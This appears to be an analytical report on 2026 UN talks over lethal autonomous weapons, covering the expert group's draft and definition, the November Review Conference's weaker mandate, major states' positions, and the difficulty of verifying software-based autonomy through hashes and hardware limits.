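Over the three years to September 2026, the CCW's expert group tried to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the result might become a treaty or voluntary guidelines. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

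The December draft prohibited autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the rest. Under the draft, states should keep these weapons under a responsible chain of command, make sure they can be switched off, and prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission without human involvement. States should also reduce automation bias "as much as possible", but the draft set no minimum review time and did not require a second source of evidence.

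On 3 September 2026 the chair told delegates that he had removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful autonomous weapons. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. Switzerland called the remaining text a "minimum substantive basis", while France, Canada and South Korea said they could accept it.

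The group adopted its report by consensus the next day, as the chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari welcomes the report as a breakthrough but thinks this definition leaves a lot open. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components. The adopted wording, "operating together", could include a distant sensor or analysis program that merely might supply information to an autonomous weapon.

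That could extend the rules to some targeting software, which Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover. It could also require lawyers to review thousands of ordinary sensors. Sari says it is unclear whether states intended this.

The UN General Assembly, which can recommend a treaty but cannot impose one, has pressed for faster progress. Its resolution 80/57 called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In 2025, 156 states backed the resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. The year before, 161 states had voted in committee for a resolution on autonomous weapons, with only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against.

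By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The decision fell to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. A clear majority there supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

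In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how this support turned into something much weaker. Løvold favours a treaty, and parts of the account rest on what delegates said in the corridors. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which usually mark disagreement, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the treaty's supporters had given up the promise of a binding result. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and an hour and a half later both phrases were gone from the text.

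The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The ICRC's view seems more accurate, because the group already had a mandate to write elements of an instrument, and a single state can still block the result under the new one.

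### What the main states want

The United States says that existing law is adequate, and it prefers voluntary norms to new treaty bans. Its delegate told the expert group in September that any text must state the law accurately and distinguish legal duties from good practice. He pointed out that states belong to different treaties. This is a fair concern for a country outside Additional Protocol I, because a text could state that everyone is bound by rules that country never accepted. The concern justifies careful drafting, but it doesn't show that new rules are unnecessary.

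Russia also argues that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. JURIST reports that Russia has asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests, and for every decision to be made by consensus. In September its delegate called the draft report "another step in the right direction". Russia's resistance in November suggests that it will accept a text on autonomous weapons more readily than a commitment to turn such a text into a treaty.

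China has supported a ban on a narrow class of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, outside human control for the whole task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If the ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, a manufacturer could avoid it by adding an off switch. Few armies want a weapon they can't stop, so the ban would restrict China's own forces very little.

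States seeking a treaty say that governments wrote the law of war with human decisions in mind and that automated targeting needs specific rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group in November. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, though some of them may not be ready to start negotiations.

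Much of the disagreement is over whether general duties are enough. The law of war sets no numerical limits on attacks, search area or error rate. New rules could set them, but the drafts have mostly repeated general duties. A binding requirement for "context-appropriate" control would leave each state to interpret the context. Voluntary guidelines with numerical limits might change practice more than a vague treaty would, at least among states that meant to follow them.

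Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue one outside the CCW. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, which let them agree on bans without facing a veto. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. Poland and the Baltic states announced in 2025 that they were leaving the mine ban because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the largest military powers could still influence manufacturers and allies, but it wouldn't directly bind the forces most likely to use such weapons against each other.

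### Checking a software setting

Inspectors can count missile silos from space, but a loitering munition looks the same whether an operator picks its target or it searches by itself. Even if an inspector found only the operator-controlled mode installed, a software update the next day could add the autonomous one. States are also unlikely to let foreign inspectors read the code, because it would reveal how to fool the weapon.

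| What an inspector could examine | What it could show | How a state could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel and number of warheads | The longest search and the most attacks possible | Launch more weapons |
| The installed software | Which modes the weapon had that day | Update it later |
| Sealed records of each attack | Who chose the target, and when | Enter false data or withhold records |
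| Behaviour under jamming | Whether it can attack without a link | Say a person had already chosen the target |
| Training and orders | How troops expect to use it | Issue secret orders |

The physical limits are the most reliable. A munition whose battery lasts 30 minutes can't search for six hours, whatever software it runs. A treaty could therefore require hardware that limits how long and how far a weapon can operate, although that would also restrict weapons that a person controls throughout.

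Records are more promising for disputed strikes. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed using a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, but the string doesn't reveal the file's contents. A state could keep the record of an attack secret and deposit only the record's hash with an international body. If investigators later requested the record, they could recompute the hash to check whether anyone had altered the file.

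A matching hash shows that nobody changed the record after the deposit, but not that the record was true when the weapon or its crew created it. Tamper-resistant hardware would make false entries harder, and investigators could look for implausible ones. For example, an entry recording that one operator personally chose 60 targets in a minute would probably be false. But a state could refuse to hand over a damaging record, and the explosion often destroys the weapon's own copy.

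The December draft has no provision for outside inspection and relies on each state to investigate its own forces. In the Asser Institute's article, León Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that current proposals leave a gap in enforcement where human control is absent. That gap matters most when a state breaks the rules on purpose, because that state would also run the inquiry.

Rules can work without inspections. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The ban had no inspectors to enforce it, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely since. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, while a drone that can keep hunting for targets after it loses its radio link offers a large advantage. Each side would also have reason to suspect the other of using this capability, and a promise not to use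 it would be hardest to trust during a battle.
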